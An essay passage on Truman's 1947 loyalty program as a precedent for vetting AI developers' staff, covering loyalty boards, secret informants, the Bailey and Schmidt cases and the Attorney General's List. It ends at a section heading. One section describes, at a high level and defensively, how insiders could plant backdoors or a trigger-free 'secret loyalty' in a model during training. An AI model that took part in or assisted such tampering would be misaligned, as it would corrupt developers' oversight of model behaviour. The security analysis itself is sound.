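# The 1947 Federal Loyalty Program (Executive Order 9835) as a Precedent for Vetting AI Developers' Staff

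## What was Executive Order 9835, and why is it compared with vetting AI staff?

President Harry S. Truman signed Executive Order 9835 on March 21, 1947, in the first months of the Cold War. The order required a loyalty investigation of every civilian employee of the US executive branch, about two million people, and of every applicant. The government wanted to know whether any of them secretly served someone else, above all the Soviet Union. AI companies, and the officials who worry about them, now ask the same question about a much smaller group, the insiders with access to the most advanced ("frontier") AI models. OpenAI and Anthropic, two leading US developers, have hired from the US intelligence services. According to a Financial Times report summarized in *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026), Anthropic's recruits fill "internal risk" roles,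 in which they monitor the company's own staff.

In 1947 the state was the employer, and it had one main enemy in mind. Today private AI companies do the hiring, and they worry about competitors as well as foreign governments. The federal government has so far mostly offered to help. *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* (Just Security, 2026) reports that a presidential memorandum of June 2026 lists "assisting with personnel vetting" among the things agencies may do for AI companies. But anyone who screens AI staff for concealed loyalties has to decide whom to investigate and what to count as evidence, as Truman's officials did. Their test was whether "reasonable grounds exist for belief that the person involved is disloyal" (*Executive Order 9835*, 1947, reproduced by Teaching American History). Boards inside each department heard the cases, and ties to organizations on a list drawn up by the Attorney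 General counted as evidence.

### How the order came about

The program had a wartime forerunner. The Hatch Act of 1939 barred from federal jobs anyone who belonged to an organization that advocated overthrowing the government. By May 1942, Attorney General Francis Biddle and a committee he had appointed had designated 47 organizations as falling under the ban. *Prelude to McCarthyism* (Goldstein 2006), which draws partly on FBI and Justice Department files, lists 21 Japanese organizations, 12 Communist ones (including "fronts," groups that officials believed the party secretly controlled), 8 Nazi, 4 Italian fascist and 2 American fascist. The names were kept almost entirely secret, and the groups had no chance to object. The wartime system was narrower than its successor in that it screened all applicants but investigated existing employees only when a specific allegation came up.

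The apparatus nearly ended with the war. In October 1945 the committee then in charge recommended that it be abolished, and Tom Clark, the new Attorney General, drafted an order to transfer its work to the Civil Service Commission, the agency that oversaw federal hiring. Then relations with Moscow broke down, inflation and strikes soured the public mood, and Republicans made Communists in government the central theme of their 1946 congressional campaign. In mid-1946 a House subcommittee called for a commission to set up a "complete and uniform" program against people "whose primary loyalty is to governments other than our own."

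Eight months before Truman signed the order, Arthur Flemming, head of the Civil Service Commission, testified at the subcommittee's closed hearings. He had no qualms about barring Communists, but he defended his agency's policy of not asking applicants about groups that had supported the loyalist side in the Spanish Civil War. Some Communists had supported that side, he said, but so had a good many respectable liberals, "undoubtedly plenty" of them now in government.

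In November the Republicans won both houses of Congress. On November 25 Truman created the President's Temporary Commission on Employee Loyalty, with one member each from the Justice, State, Treasury, War and Navy departments and the Civil Service Commission. Its chairman, A. Devitt Vanech, was a Justice Department official close to FBI director J. Edgar Hoover. In the founding order (Truman Library, *Establishing the President's Temporary Commission on Employee Loyalty*), Truman asked the members, among other things, whether existing procedures already gave adequate protection and how to guarantee accused employees a fair hearing. They had until February 1, 1947, to answer.

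The commission sent form letters to about 50 agencies and heard five witnesses, which was a thin inquiry into the loyalty of two million people. Its report reached Truman on March 2, a month late, and recommended investigating every employee and future applicant. It defined neither "disloyal" nor "reasonable grounds." On March 17 the Supreme Court declined to hear an appeal in *Friedman v. Schwellenbach*, in which lower courts had left the government wide freedom to dismiss people over their associations. Truman signed the order four days later and adopted the commission's standard and criteria.

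### Two dozen Communists, and "even one"

Clark's testimony seems to have mattered most. By Goldstein's account, the Attorney General told the commission that the federal government employed about two dozen Communists, or roughly one in 83,000 of its two million employees. He argued that the commission should judge the problem not by numbers but by "the serious threat which even one disloyal person constitutes" to the government's security. The commission made this its core conclusion, and the whole program depended on the argument because the numbers alone could not justify it.

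Clark had a point, because the damage a spy can do depends on what the spy can reach, and one person in a sensitive office can do more than a hundred elsewhere. That is a reason to vet the people in sensitive offices closely. But the order covered all employees, whether or not they ever saw a secret, so it applied reasoning that suited codebreakers to postal clerks as well.

The "even one" standard also leaves out the loyal employees who might be wrongly condemned. If, for illustration, the investigators had caught all 24 of Clark's Communists and wrongly condemned only one in every thousand loyal employees, they would have condemned about 2,000 loyal people, or more than 80 for each Communist. A rule that treats one disloyal employee as intolerable sets no limit on that number. It also gives investigators no point at which to stop, because failing to find a disloyal employee doesn't prove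 that there are none.

Truman does not seem to have been alarmed. On February 28, 1947, three weeks before he signed the order, he wrote to George Earle, whom Goldstein identifies as governor of Pennsylvania, that people were "very much wrought up about the Communist 'bugaboo'" but that he thought "the country is perfectly safe so far as Communism is concerned." His White House counsel, Clark Clifford, wrote in a 1991 memoir that his "greatest regret" from decades of government service was that he had not made "more of an effort to kill the loyalty program at its inception." He blamed the program on pressure from Hoover and Attorney General Clark, who wanted wider investigative powers for the FBI. Clifford was writing more than forty years later, when few people still wanted credit for the program, so his account is somewhat less reliable than Truman's letter, which dates from the time.

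Truman took a different line in his public statement of November 14, 1947 (Truman Library, 1947). He presented the program as a fair procedure, said the government "must be the model of a fair employer," and described membership in an organization as "simply one piece of evidence." He may well have meant it. Benson and Warner (1996), in *Venona*, a documentary history published by two US intelligence agencies, also see a partly political motive, but a defensive one. They think Truman hoped the order would head off free-ranging investigations by Congress and a harsher loyalty law drafted by Republicans.

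### The spies were real

Officials did have reason to fear Soviet espionage. In the autumn of 1945 Igor Gouzenko, a code clerk at the Soviet embassy in Ottawa, defected and told the Canadian authorities that Soviet intelligence had penetrated the Manhattan Project, the wartime program to build the atomic bomb. A few weeks later Elizabeth Bentley, an American who had worked as a courier and handled agents for Soviet intelligence, gave the FBI details of spies in the State and Treasury departments, the Pentagon and the White House. By the middle of November, according to Benson and Warner, the White House had heard accusations against dozens of government employees, including Assistant Secretary of the Treasury Harry Dexter White. Truman's staff had therefore had those names for fifteen months when he wrote of a "bugaboo".

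Later evidence confirmed much of what the defectors had said. At least four Soviet agents had worked at the Los Alamos bomb laboratory alone. The best evidence came from Soviet telegrams that US Army codebreakers slowly learned to read, in a project later known as Venona. William Crowell, a deputy director of the National Security Agency who had worked on the project, wrote in the foreword to Benson and Warner's volume that there "can no longer be any doubt" about widespread and successful Soviet espionage in the 1940s. He added that Soviet intelligence could count on help from local Communist parties. Party membership was therefore of some value as a clue to spying, but it was a weak clue, since the American party had between 50,000 and 75,000 members before the war.

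Clark's two dozen were known Communists on the payroll, while Bentley's list was of alleged spies. The commission aimed its remedy at the Communists. Officials could for the time being do little about the people the defectors had named except check the stories and limit the suspects' access to sensitive information, because they lacked evidence that would stand up in court. The codebreakers could not help yet. Meredith Gardner, the linguist who reconstructed the Soviet codebook, wrote his first special report on the messages for a handful of senior Army officials in the summer of 1947, after the loyalty program had become law.

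### What an insider at an AI company could do

A trained AI model is a very large file of numbers called **model weights**, which are adjusted during training on enormous quantities of data until the model performs well. The policy research institute RAND describes the weights as encoding a model's core capabilities and as the crown jewels of an AI organization. Weights are an unusual kind of secret because, unlike a blueprint, they are the finished product. Anyone who copies the file and has enough computing power can run the model without having paid to develop it and without the limits its developer set on its use.

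**Training infrastructure** means the computers, code and data pipelines a company uses to train its models. A person with access to it can change how a model behaves, and may not need to take anything out of the building. One method is to install a backdoor, a hidden behavior that appears only in response to a particular trigger. *AI Integrity* (2026) warns that companies watch for outsiders who plant bad data on the public internet but may underestimate insiders at the later stages of training, where simple, published techniques would be enough to install a backdoor. Such an attack is somewhat easier to catch because it leaves its trigger phrases in plain text in the training data. The paper treats a model with a "secret loyalty" as a greater concern, because it would need no trigger and would serve the attacker's ends in many kinds of situations. The 1947 question of loyalty therefore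 applies to both the employee and the model.

An **insider** is a person with authorized access who could misuse it, knowingly or not. Insiders have an advantage over outside hackers because they start with valid credentials and know the organization's systems. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026) cites a Chinese news report, relayed by Reuters, of an intern who allegedly sabotaged the training of a model by tampering with its code. Little is known about the incident, but if the report is right, an insider doesn't need to be senior to do this kind of harm. Insider theft is better documented. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) recounts the case of a former Google engineer whom a US court convicted of stealing thousands of pages of AI trade secrets for China's benefit. Securing a model's weights doesn't protect everything worth stealing, because research insights can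 leak through a conversation or a glance at a screen, as a separate RAND report points out.

Insiders may misuse their access for many reasons. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026) mentions personal grievances, misguided ideology and espionage for a foreign state, and notes that even leading developers admit they cannot yet defend themselves against insiders who work with a capable intelligence service. Another reason is a **hidden allegiance**, a concealed commitment to another state, company, group, person or cause that could guide how an insider uses access. It may form before or after the person is hired. According to Constantin, Anthropic told investors in 2026 that people had sought jobs there under false identities, and warned that state-backed actors and competitors could pressure staff who had joined honestly.

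Clark's "even one" argument is stronger when applied to AI companies. *AI Security Priorities* says that a single compromised insider could steal years of research in minutes. A 2025 essay in War on the Rocks, a national security magazine, likens the leading AI laboratories to private nuclear facilities. If that is even roughly right, the argument is a serious one for staff who can copy the weights or alter the training. It is much weaker for the rest of the company, which is why current proposals mostly match scrutiny to access.

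### Loyalty, suitability and security risk

People often confuse three judgments, any of which can lead to someone losing a job or access to a system. *Loyalty* is about whose side someone is on. *Suitability* is fitness for the work, including competence, honesty and ordinary good conduct. *Security risk* is about whether giving this person this access would be dangerous, for whatever reason.

Someone can fail on loyalty, suitability or security risk without failing on the other two. A loyal and skilled engineer may still be a security risk because she has gambling debts or because her parents live where a hostile government can threaten them. An applicant who lies about a degree is unsuitable but may have no foreign ties. A convinced Communist who sorted mail in 1947 might have counted as disloyal under Truman's order despite having access to almost no secrets. The categories do overlap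 in practice. The US government's current guidelines for judging access, which Just Security suggests AI companies adapt for their most sensitive roles, consider financial vulnerability and foreign influence, but also "foreign preference," which is close to disloyalty.

The difference between being exposed to pressure and being disloyal matters most for what happens to the employee. A company that thinks an engineer is too exposed to pressure can keep her away from the model weights and give her other work without accusing her of anything. A finding of disloyalty is a judgment about her as a person, and it stays with her after she leaves the job. Executive Order 9835 set the standard for refusing to hire people and for removing them, but had no provision for moving an employee whose loyalty was in doubt to a less sensitive post. Statutes from 1942 and 1946 already allowed certain departments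 to remove employees summarily without finding them disloyal, and the order expressly exempted those removals from its rules, including those on hearings.

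## How did a loyalty case run, from name check to dismissal?

For people already in federal service, a loyalty case began when their department sent the FBI the names of all its employees, as Executive Order 9835 required (text reproduced by Teaching American History). The FBI checked the names against its records and reported anyone about whom it held "substantial evidence" of conduct or associations that counted against loyalty. The head of the department then decided what further investigation to make. The order required no further steps for employees about whom the FBI had no such evidence.

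Applicants faced a wider search. Investigators had to consult the files of the FBI, the Civil Service Commission and military and naval intelligence, police records from the places where the applicant had lived and worked, and the applicant's schools, former employers and references. They also had to check the files of the House Committee on Un-American Activities, which investigated alleged Communists. Any "derogatory information" about an applicant's loyalty led to a full investigation, and the order didn't say how serious or reliable the information had to be. Applicants could start work before the check was complete, but kept the job only if the result was favorable.

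The FBI had more control in practice than the order's text suggests. The order also allowed departments and the Civil Service Commission to investigate, but Truman announced in November 1947 that he was looking to the FBI for all loyalty investigations. According to Emerson and Helfeld's *Loyalty Among Government Employees* (1948), an early law review study, the FBI apparently investigated on its own initiative whenever a name check turned up something unfavorable. It also opened cases when it received a complaint.

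The Civil Service Commission kept a central index of everyone whom any department had investigated for loyalty since September 1939, even if nothing came of the investigation. The order required the index to show which agencies had investigated each person, but did not require it to record the outcome.

### Charges, hearing and appeal

A loyalty board first reviewed the case using only the results of the investigation. If it took an unfavorable view, the employee received written charges and could answer them in writing. The employee could also ask for a hearing, bring a lawyer or another representative, and present witnesses and affidavits (sworn written statements). The board that heard the defense had therefore often already formed a view of the case.

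The order required charges detailed enough for the employee to prepare a defense, but they had to be only as specific as the department, in its own discretion, thought security allowed. The employee could present witnesses, though nobody could compel them to attend. The department could not dismiss anyone for disloyalty before the hearing and appeals, but its head could suspend the employee at any point while the case was pending.

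An employee who lost could appeal to the head of the department, and then to the Loyalty Review Board. The Review Board formally gave only an "advisory recommendation," because the order made each department head personally responsible for keeping disloyal people out. But Emerson and Helfeld found that departments treated the Board's decisions as binding. This could help the accused, as when the Postmaster General found a postal clerk disloyal but accepted the Board's decision after it disagreed.

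How well these rights protected employees depended a good deal on where they worked. Kalven's *The Federal Loyalty-Security Program* reviews Eleanor Bontecou's 1953 book of the same title, for which she studied 75 loyalty cases through transcripts and interviews. She found that boards differed in how they questioned people, how specific they made the charges, how much adverse information they disclosed and whether they made sure the employee had a lawyer. The Review Board didn't impose a common practice. It also had decisions stated only in the summary words of the order, without reasons, so no precedents developed to settle what "disloyal" meant.

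The Review Board insisted that departments bring charges if an employee's file held any derogatory information, and it preferred to clear people only after a full hearing. Most of those charged cleared themselves, but a short conversation might have made many of their hearings unnecessary, since the FBI does not seem to have interviewed employees before reporting on them.

### Informants who could stay unnamed

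The most important exception let the FBI refuse to name a confidential informant, even to the department deciding the case, on two conditions. The FBI had to tell the department enough about the informant for an "adequate evaluation" of what he or she had said. It also had to state in writing that secrecy was essential, either to protect the informant or to investigate other cases. The order forbade investigators to withhold a source when secrecy was not essential.

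On paper this was a narrow exception with sensible limits, made because an informant inside the Communist Party is of no further use once the party knows who the informant is. FBI reports were also supposed to contain unevaluated statements, and Bontecou agreed with Hoover that they had to. She found that the reports often included material in the employee's favor. Kalven saw no harm in unevaluated reports if a later stage tested them, as a criminal trial would. In loyalty cases the only later stage was the hearing, and boards often decided cases on the reports alone.

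### The case of Dorothy Bailey

Readers can follow one loyalty case from beginning to end in *Bailey v. Richardson et al* (1950), a decision of the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court. The majority set out the facts, and Judge Edgerton quoted from the hearings in his dissent.

Dorothy Bailey trained staff at the United States Employment Service. She had entered federal service in August 1939, lost her job in a staff reduction in June 1947 and returned the following spring on the condition that the Civil Service Commission could remove her if an investigation within eighteen months found grounds to disqualify her. One of the Commission's regional loyalty boards therefore took her case, instead of a board in her own agency. Edgerton described her job as "wholly nonsensitive" and noted that her efficiency rating was high.

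On July 31, 1948, two months after her reinstatement, the regional board sent her an interrogatory, a set of written questions to answer under oath. It stated that the Commission had "received information" that she was or had been a member of the Communist Party, had attended its meetings and had often associated with known members. It also linked her to two organizations on the Attorney General's List, the American League for Peace and Democracy and the Washington Committee for Democratic Action. It gave no dates or places and named no accusers.

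Bailey denied all of it, except that she had briefly belonged to the American League. She also acknowledged going to one Communist meeting in 1932, when she was a student at Bryn Mawr College and her seminar was studying party platforms. She asserted her loyalty to the United States and asked for a hearing.

At the hearing the board's chairman said, "Nobody has presented any charges." In his view the board was only inquiring whether reasonable grounds existed. Four people testified for her, although doing so in a loyalty case took some courage. The pastor of her Methodist church said the accusation had left him "dumfounded." Three Employment Service officials who had known her for years were just as incredulous, and one called the idea "inconceivable." Others sent affidavits, and nobody testified against her.

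One board member, Mr. Blair, asked whether she had ever written to the Red Cross about "the segregation of blood," meaning the separation of blood from Black and white donors. She didn't recall doing so, and when he pressed her for her own position, she said she had no personal opinion. It is hard to see what any answer could have told the board about her loyalty. Blair later explained in a letter why he had asked. Bontecou thought it unfair to treat any single question as proof of what the boards counted as disloyalty, but such questions were common and made the program look like a test of conformity.

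On November 1, 1948, the regional board announced that "on all the evidence" there were reasonable grounds to believe Bailey disloyal. Everything said or submitted at the hearing favored her, so the finding must have rested on the FBI's confidential reports, which the government admitted the board had considered. The board barred her from civil service examinations for three years and instructed her agency to dismiss her.

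She appealed to the Loyalty Review Board and brought affidavits from some 70 people, among them bankers, company officers and government officials. She also tried to prove that she was not a Communist by showing where she had publicly disagreed with the party. She favored the Marshall Plan, the American aid program for Europe, which the party opposed. In 1940, while the Soviet Union had a pact with Nazi Germany, she had criticized the Soviet position and favored sending American supplies to the Allies. She had also urged her union's officers to sign sworn statements that they were not Communists.

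Members of the Review Board's panel then described some of the secret reports to her. According to one, she was a party member in Washington by 1935. The source of a second inferred that she was a member because she had associated with known Communists for seven or eight years. A third informant thought she was either a member or "entirely controlled" by the local party leaders. When her lawyer asked whether one of these statements was under oath, the Review Board's chairman, Mr. Richardson, answered, "I don't think so." He could say only that the FBI had certified the sources of five or six reports as "experienced and entirely reliable."

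Bailey wanted to know who the informants were because factions in her union had been quarreling, and a rival there might have had a motive to denounce her. If she could not have the names, she wanted to know at least whether the informants had been active in the union. Richardson said, "I haven't the slightest knowledge as to who they were."

On February 9, 1949, Richardson notified her agency that the finding stood and asked it to remove her from the rolls. The full Review Board declined to reconsider the case. In 1950, the appeals court upheld the dismissal but not the three-year bar.

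Richardson's answer suggests that the board had not met the order's condition for keeping informants secret. The FBI was supposed to supply enough information about its sources for someone else to evaluate what they said. The panel had the FBI's opinion that the sources were reliable, but knew too little about them to answer a question about a possible grudge.

The majority of the appeals court disagreed, reasoning that if accused employees could demand informants' names, the President would have to choose between keeping people he reasonably suspected and exposing the informants and methods he used to detect disloyalty. It also noted that Bailey had competent lawyers throughout and two hearings, and that both boards accepted everything she offered. Edgerton did not object to keeping the names secret. He argued that when an investigation produced only anonymous accusations, the government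 should use them as leads to evidence, and if it found none, clear the employee or drop the case. Someone who doesn't know when or where she is supposed to have done something cannot offer an alibi or show that the informant mistook her for somebody else.

Edgerton's argument seems to me the stronger one for a job like Bailey's, since keeping her on would have exposed no secrets. The majority's dilemma is harder to resolve when the suspect handles codes or weapons designs, and Edgerton expressly did not address sensitive posts.

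### Truman's assurance

Eight months before Bailey received her interrogatory, Truman had promised federal employees a fairer process. In his statement of November 14, 1947, reproduced by the Truman Library, he said he did not want them to fear that they were the objects of a "witch hunt." "Rumor, gossip, or suspicion will not be sufficient" for a dismissal, he said. He also said that the boards would not be "kangaroo" courts and that security might prevent full disclosure of the charges only in "some unusual situations."

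Bailey got the lawyer, the witnesses and the appeal he had described. Bontecou found that the officials who ran such hearings were, on the whole, conscientious and free of the "animus of the witch hunter." But they dismissed Bailey on unsworn statements from people they could not identify, some of whom reported what they believed rather than what they knew, which is hard to distinguish from rumor.

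Her case was extreme because all the adverse testimony came from confidential informants, but it was not unusual for accusers to be absent. Adverse witnesses appeared in person in only seven of Bontecou's 75 cases, and in six of those their appearance was decisive. Bontecou acknowledged that her cases were not a representative sample, but the six suggest that boards learned something from seeing an accuser that they could not get from a file.

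Truman had also said he understood the "stigma" of removal for disloyalty. The boards were careful to keep their decisions from the general public but thought it proper to inform a dismissed employee's prospective employers. According to Kalven, the Review Board's chairman acknowledged that this would mean a man "is ruined everywhere and forever."

### From "reasonable grounds" to "reasonable doubt"

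The boards that heard Bailey's case had to find reasonable grounds to believe she was disloyal. On April 28, 1951, Truman changed that test with Executive Order 10241, *Amending Executive Order No. 9835* (Truman, 1951), which let a board recommend removal if "there is a reasonable doubt as to the loyalty of the person involved." The rest of the program stayed the same.

The difference matters most when the evidence is inconclusive. Suppose a board has one unsworn report that a clerk attended Communist meetings, the clerk's sworn denial, and no way to check either. Under the 1947 standard the board should keep him, because it has no good reason to believe the report, but under the 1951 standard it may dismiss him because it can't be sure the report is false. Reasonable doubt, which protects the accused in a criminal trial, was now enough to dismiss an employee. *Executive Orders 9835 and 10450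 (1947, 1953)*, an encyclopedia entry, describes the change as effectively shifting the burden of proof.

The same appeals court, the D.C. Circuit, explained the two tests in *Jason v. Summerfield, Postmaster General* (1954). The first required a justifiable conclusion that the employee was disloyal at the time of the decision, so past disloyalty alone was not enough. The second allowed removal on information too weak to support that conclusion, if it raised a reasonable doubt about the employee's loyalty. The judges did not know why Truman had changed the test, but they mentioned the Korean War and the possibility that he thought the Review Board had been reading the old standard too narrowly.

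The Civil Service Commission had already adopted "reasonable doubt" in March 1942 as its test for wartime applicants. According to Emerson and Helfeld, officials had generally relied on a stricter rule to dismiss people already in service, the Hatch Act's ban on members of revolutionary organizations, extended to people who personally advocated changing the government by force. The 1951 order therefore exposed established employees to a test that officials had used mainly on newcomers. The order is also hard to reconcile with Truman's promise that suspicion would not be enough.

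The stricter 1947 wording had not protected Bailey, however. A standard of proof protects people only if the rules also limit what counts as proof, and her boards had treated the FBI's secret reports as part of "all the evidence."

### Cleared employees, tried again

The new standard also reopened old cases. On May 23, 1951, the Loyalty Review Board told departments to decide again every case in which an employee who still worked there had first lost and then won on appeal. The board had been considering what to do about some 9,300 people in this and other categories.

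One of them was Jason, the postal clerk whom the Review Board had cleared after the Postmaster General ruled against him. He had worked at the Philadelphia post office from 1923 until 1945, when he became a national officer of a postal union. He was first charged in 1948 and won his appeal in November 1950. In January 1952 the department served him with the same ten charges, based on the same investigation, and only the standard had changed. This time he lost at every stage of the hearings and appeals, and he was dismissed in April 1953.

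The order allowed the Review Board to hear only the cases of people whom a loyalty board had recommended for dismissal. But the Review Board adopted a regulation that also let it call up and reverse decisions in an employee's favor, a power it called "post-audit."

The Review Board used this power against a Yale professor of medicine named Peters, whose case the U.S. Supreme Court described in *Peters v. Hobby* (1955). Peters advised the government on medical research grants for four to ten days a year, and the work gave him no access to classified material. His agency's board cleared him in 1949. After the standard changed, the agency's board tried him on sixteen charges, heard eighteen witnesses on his behalf and cleared him again in May 1952. The Review Board held its own hearing the following spring. As before, Peters presented the only evidence at the hearing, and the file contained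 unsworn statements from informants, some of whom the board could not identify. The Review Board found a reasonable doubt about his loyalty and barred him from federal service for three years. The Supreme Court later ruled that the board had no power to take up the case.

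## What counted as membership, affiliation or sympathetic association?

Whichever standard of proof a loyalty board applied, it needed facts to apply it to. Part V of Executive Order 9835 listed six kinds of conduct and ties that a board could consider. Paraphrased from the text on the Truman Library's website, they were:

- (a) sabotage or espionage, attempts at either, or knowingly associating with spies or saboteurs;
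- (b) treason or sedition, or advocating them;
- (c) advocating revolution, force or violence to change the constitutional form of government;
- (d) deliberately disclosing confidential government information without authority, in circumstances that might indicate disloyalty;
- (e) acting so as to serve another government's interests in preference to those of the United States;
- (f) "membership in, affiliation with or sympathetic association with" a group on the Attorney General's List.

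Items (a) through (e) concern what a person did, advocated or knew. Associating with spies, for example, counted only if the employee did it "knowingly." Item (f) omits that word and covers ties to organizations chosen by the Attorney General. A board could therefore apply it to an employee without finding that she had done, said or known anything disloyal.

Most cases came under item (f). In May 1948 Seth Richardson, the Loyalty Review Board's chairman, told the board that "the overwhelming number of cases" concerned membership, affiliation or activity in listed groups, according to History News Network's *The Attorney General's List of Subversive Organizations*.

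### Three undefined ties

The order defined none of the three ties, and it set no time limit even on *membership*, which seems the most definite of them. Bailey's board asked about past as well as present membership, and the only membership she admitted had been brief and was over. Hardly any entry on the List had a date. The Veterans Administration's *Employee Loyalty Program* (1948), a circular that gave the agency's staff the names of the listed groups, includes one exception, "Nature Friends of America (since 1935)." Somebody at the Justice Department evidently thought that this group had changed in 1935 and that its earlier members should not suffer for it.

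A membership record doesn't show what a person knew or did. An organizer who took instructions from the Communist Party and a subscriber who wanted a discount on books could belong to the same group.

*Affiliation* presumably meant some connection short of joining, but the order left open whether donating, subscribing or attending one meeting was enough. The American Social History Project's *A Postal Worker Testifies Before the Loyalty-Security Program* reproduces charges from 1954 against a substitute postal clerk. One was that in January 1948 his name had been on the general mailing list of the Joint Anti-Fascist Refugee Committee, a listed charity that helped refugees from Franco's Spain. The clerk could not remember ever getting mail from it. His case came under the order that replaced Truman's, but the mailing list dated from the loyalty program's first year.

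*Sympathetic association* was looser still, and on a broad reading it required no dealings with the group. Because the Communist Party was on the List, a board could treat friendship with a Communist, or marriage to one, as sympathetic association with the party. The postal clerk also had to answer for his wife's alleged membership in the Young Communist League, and for "Communist literature" on his shelves and "Communist art" on his walls. He testified that he had bought Marx's *Das Kapital* for a college course and found it "a little dull and tedious," and that his pictures were reproductions of Picasso, Renoir and Modigliani. By his own account he had opposed his national union's pro-Communist policies as a local officer, but he lost his job and his appeals.

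The armed services, which screened soldiers separately, went further. Rowland Watts of the Workers Defense League studied 110 Army cases in 1955. *Civil Liberties*, Goldbloom's review of that year, reports that one soldier was charged with associating with his mother-in-law, who had died ten years before he met her daughter.

### Ruth Schmidt and the bookshop

Ruth Schmidt, a geologist at the Interior Department, was charged only under item (f). In *Memorandum*, Compton (1950), the secretary of the department's loyalty board, notified her on August 15 of a charge that linked her to a listed group, the Washington Book Shop Association, by membership, affiliation and sympathetic association. Because he alleged all three ties, he did not have to decide which applied.

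Most of the particulars concerned meetings. Schmidt had chaired one in May 1946 on the "Political Implications of Atomic Energy," and the shop's newsletter had named her as publicity director of its forum committee. She had chaired committees and introduced speakers. She had also attended a forum in October 1947, a lecture in March 1948 and four meetings in 1949. Compton gave the exact dates, so somebody had probably been recording attendance. In a November 1947 statement, reproduced by the Truman Library, Truman had assured federal employees that "they are not being spied upon." Compton did not allege that Schmidt had said or done anything disloyal, or that she knew of any Communist control of the shop.

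Schmidt gives her own account in *Ruth A.M. Schmidt letter 2* (2014), the published text of her reply to a letter from the board. She had moved to Washington in 1943 and disliked its racial segregation. In 1945, reading Richard Wright's *Black Boy* made her want to do something about it, and she joined the shop that August because it was a cooperative that advertised interracial events. As she remembered it, she asked for the atomic energy forum herself, to publicize a bill that a scientists' association supported and that Congress later passed. She sat on the shop's executive board for four months in 1947, when its members discussed how to get authors to speak for free and where to find cheap halls that would admit both Black and white audiences.

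When the List came out that December, Schmidt was "dismayed" to find the shop on it. She went there, asked a clerk for a copy of its constitution, and found nothing in it to explain the listing. She kept going to occasional meetings for a year or so.

Her letter doesn't prove that the shop was harmless, since the organizers of a well-run front would have kept party business away from someone like her. But Schmidt's loyalty had little to do with who controlled the shop. A suspicious board might hold the later meetings against her, because by then she knew the government's opinion of the shop. But the Attorney General had given no reasons for that opinion, so she could judge the shop only by what she saw there.

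In January 1951 the board voted unanimously to clear her, according to the Consortium Library's *Found to be Loyal*. She faced charges again in April 1954, after the rules had changed. The Consortium Library's *1954 Security Hearing Board Investigation* reports that the new charges cited the same membership and added her association with other members of the bookshop. She again had to hire a lawyer and collect affidavits from her acquaintances.

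### How the Attorney General compiled the List

The order required an "appropriate investigation and determination" before the Attorney General designated a group, but it set no criteria and did not mention hearings. The Justice Department did the work in secret. Many of its files seem to be lost and others remain classified, but Goldstein reconstructed much of what happened.

Early in April 1947 the FBI sent the department the names of 41 organizations without supporting write-ups. They were the Communist Party, 38 alleged fronts, the Nazi Party and the Ku Klux Klan. The FBI kept adding names until the fall, while complaining about the workload. Meanwhile the Civil Service Commission was pressing for the List so that loyalty boards could start work. At the end of May, Attorney General Clark told a reporter that it would probably be ready within a month.

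From September 19 to October 31, 33 Justice Department lawyers worked full time on the Attorney General's List, including some weekends. By December the department had considered 449 groups. If the lawyers did most of this work in those six weeks, each group got, on average, a little over two working days of one lawyer's time.

The Justice Department carried over the 47 groups from the wartime list without reviewing them. In 1952 the head of its Criminal Division reported that the department had incomplete files or none on many of the fascist groups, and that the original reasons for designating them were unknown.

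The lawyers had no settled criteria. Under one draft from July 1947, "consistently opposing" laws meant to strengthen national security would have counted against a group, something any pacifist society might do. Two special assistants to the Attorney General, David Edelstein and Joseph Duggan, wrote a longer draft that they did not intend for publication. They understood the criteria to be "elastic and flexible" and to cover matters that often lay in "the operation of the mind." Goldstein found no evidence that the department adopted either draft, and its lawyers were still writing occasional memorandums on the question 25 years later.

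None of the groups got notice or a hearing. An FBI memorandum of April 1947 recorded Hoover's "very grave doubts" about hearings and advice to Clark that allowing them might bring lawsuits and leave him no time to produce a list. Clark came to the same view, though he admitted to Congress that December that doing without hearings was "a little bit contrary to our usual conception of democratic process," and said this was why he had put so many lawyers on the job. In 1961, by then a Supreme Court justice, he told law students that "perhaps we should" have heard the groups first.

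Officials originally expected to keep the List secret because they feared that the groups would go underground or change their names. The calls to publish it came mainly from liberal critics, including the American Civil Liberties Union and Eleanor Roosevelt, who reasonably argued that people needed to know which groups to stay out of. But publication also gave everyone else a blacklist to use. An AI company that kept a list of worrying affiliations would face the same choice between secrecy and publication.

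Goldstein thinks Clark published the List as part of a deliberate campaign to destroy dissident groups. Clark did tell Congress in February 1948 that public listing was one part of a program to "isolate subversive movements." But he testified eight months after announcing that he would publish the List, so his testimony is better evidence of how he came to see the List than of why he released it.

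Clark sent the List to the Loyalty Review Board on November 24, 1947, and the Board circulated it on December 4. Schrecker (1994), in *The Attorney General's List of Totalitarian, Fascist, Communist, Subversive, and Other organizations*, counts 93 groups on this first version. At its largest, the List had almost 300. Many of them no longer existed. In the November 1950 version, all 22 of the mainly Japanese groups under "Totalitarian" were defunct, as were 21 of the 22 entries under "Fascist." A defunct group could not object to being listed, and an employee who had belonged to it could not show good faith by resigning. Some entries were also very broad, such as "Shinto Temples" in the Veterans Administration's circular.

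### From federal hiring to hotel rooms

Officially the List existed only to help judge the loyalty of federal employees, but within a few years officials and private organizations were using it for other purposes. The State Department denied passports to members of listed groups, the Treasury took away the groups' tax exemptions, and immigration officials used the List in deportation cases. The Veterans Administration refused members education benefits under the GI Bill, and Congress barred them from federally subsidized public housing. Many states and cities made their employees swear that they belonged to no listed group. A Texas law required a similar oath, covering the previous five years, from anyone whose textbook the public schools adopted.

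Private organizations then began using the List too. Defense contractors consulted it, as did hotels before renting out rooms, and CBS News used it to screen its employees. This is understandable, since a hotel manager had no means of investigating a political group and the government appeared to have done so already.

These users adopted the names without the program's limited safeguards. A loyalty board was supposed to consider membership along with "all the evidence," and the employee could explain it at a hearing, whereas a Texas textbook author could only sign or decline to sign.

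The listed groups suffered badly. The Joint Anti-Fascist Refugee Committee, which had given refugees more than a million dollars in cash, complained in court that donors, "especially present and prospective civil servants," had cut back or stopped giving, and that it had trouble finding places to meet. The U.S. Supreme Court summarized the complaint in 1951, when it allowed the committee and two other groups to contest their listing. Justice Department officials considered these effects a success. According to History News Network, one of them wrote in the 1950s that after a group's designation "it only became a question of time as to its final dissolution."

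Goldbloom reports that in June 1955 the Senate Internal Security Subcommittee, which was itself hunting for Communists, criticized the wider uses of the List. It believed the List was meant to show government departments where they needed to investigate further.

### Could item (f) find a secret Communist?

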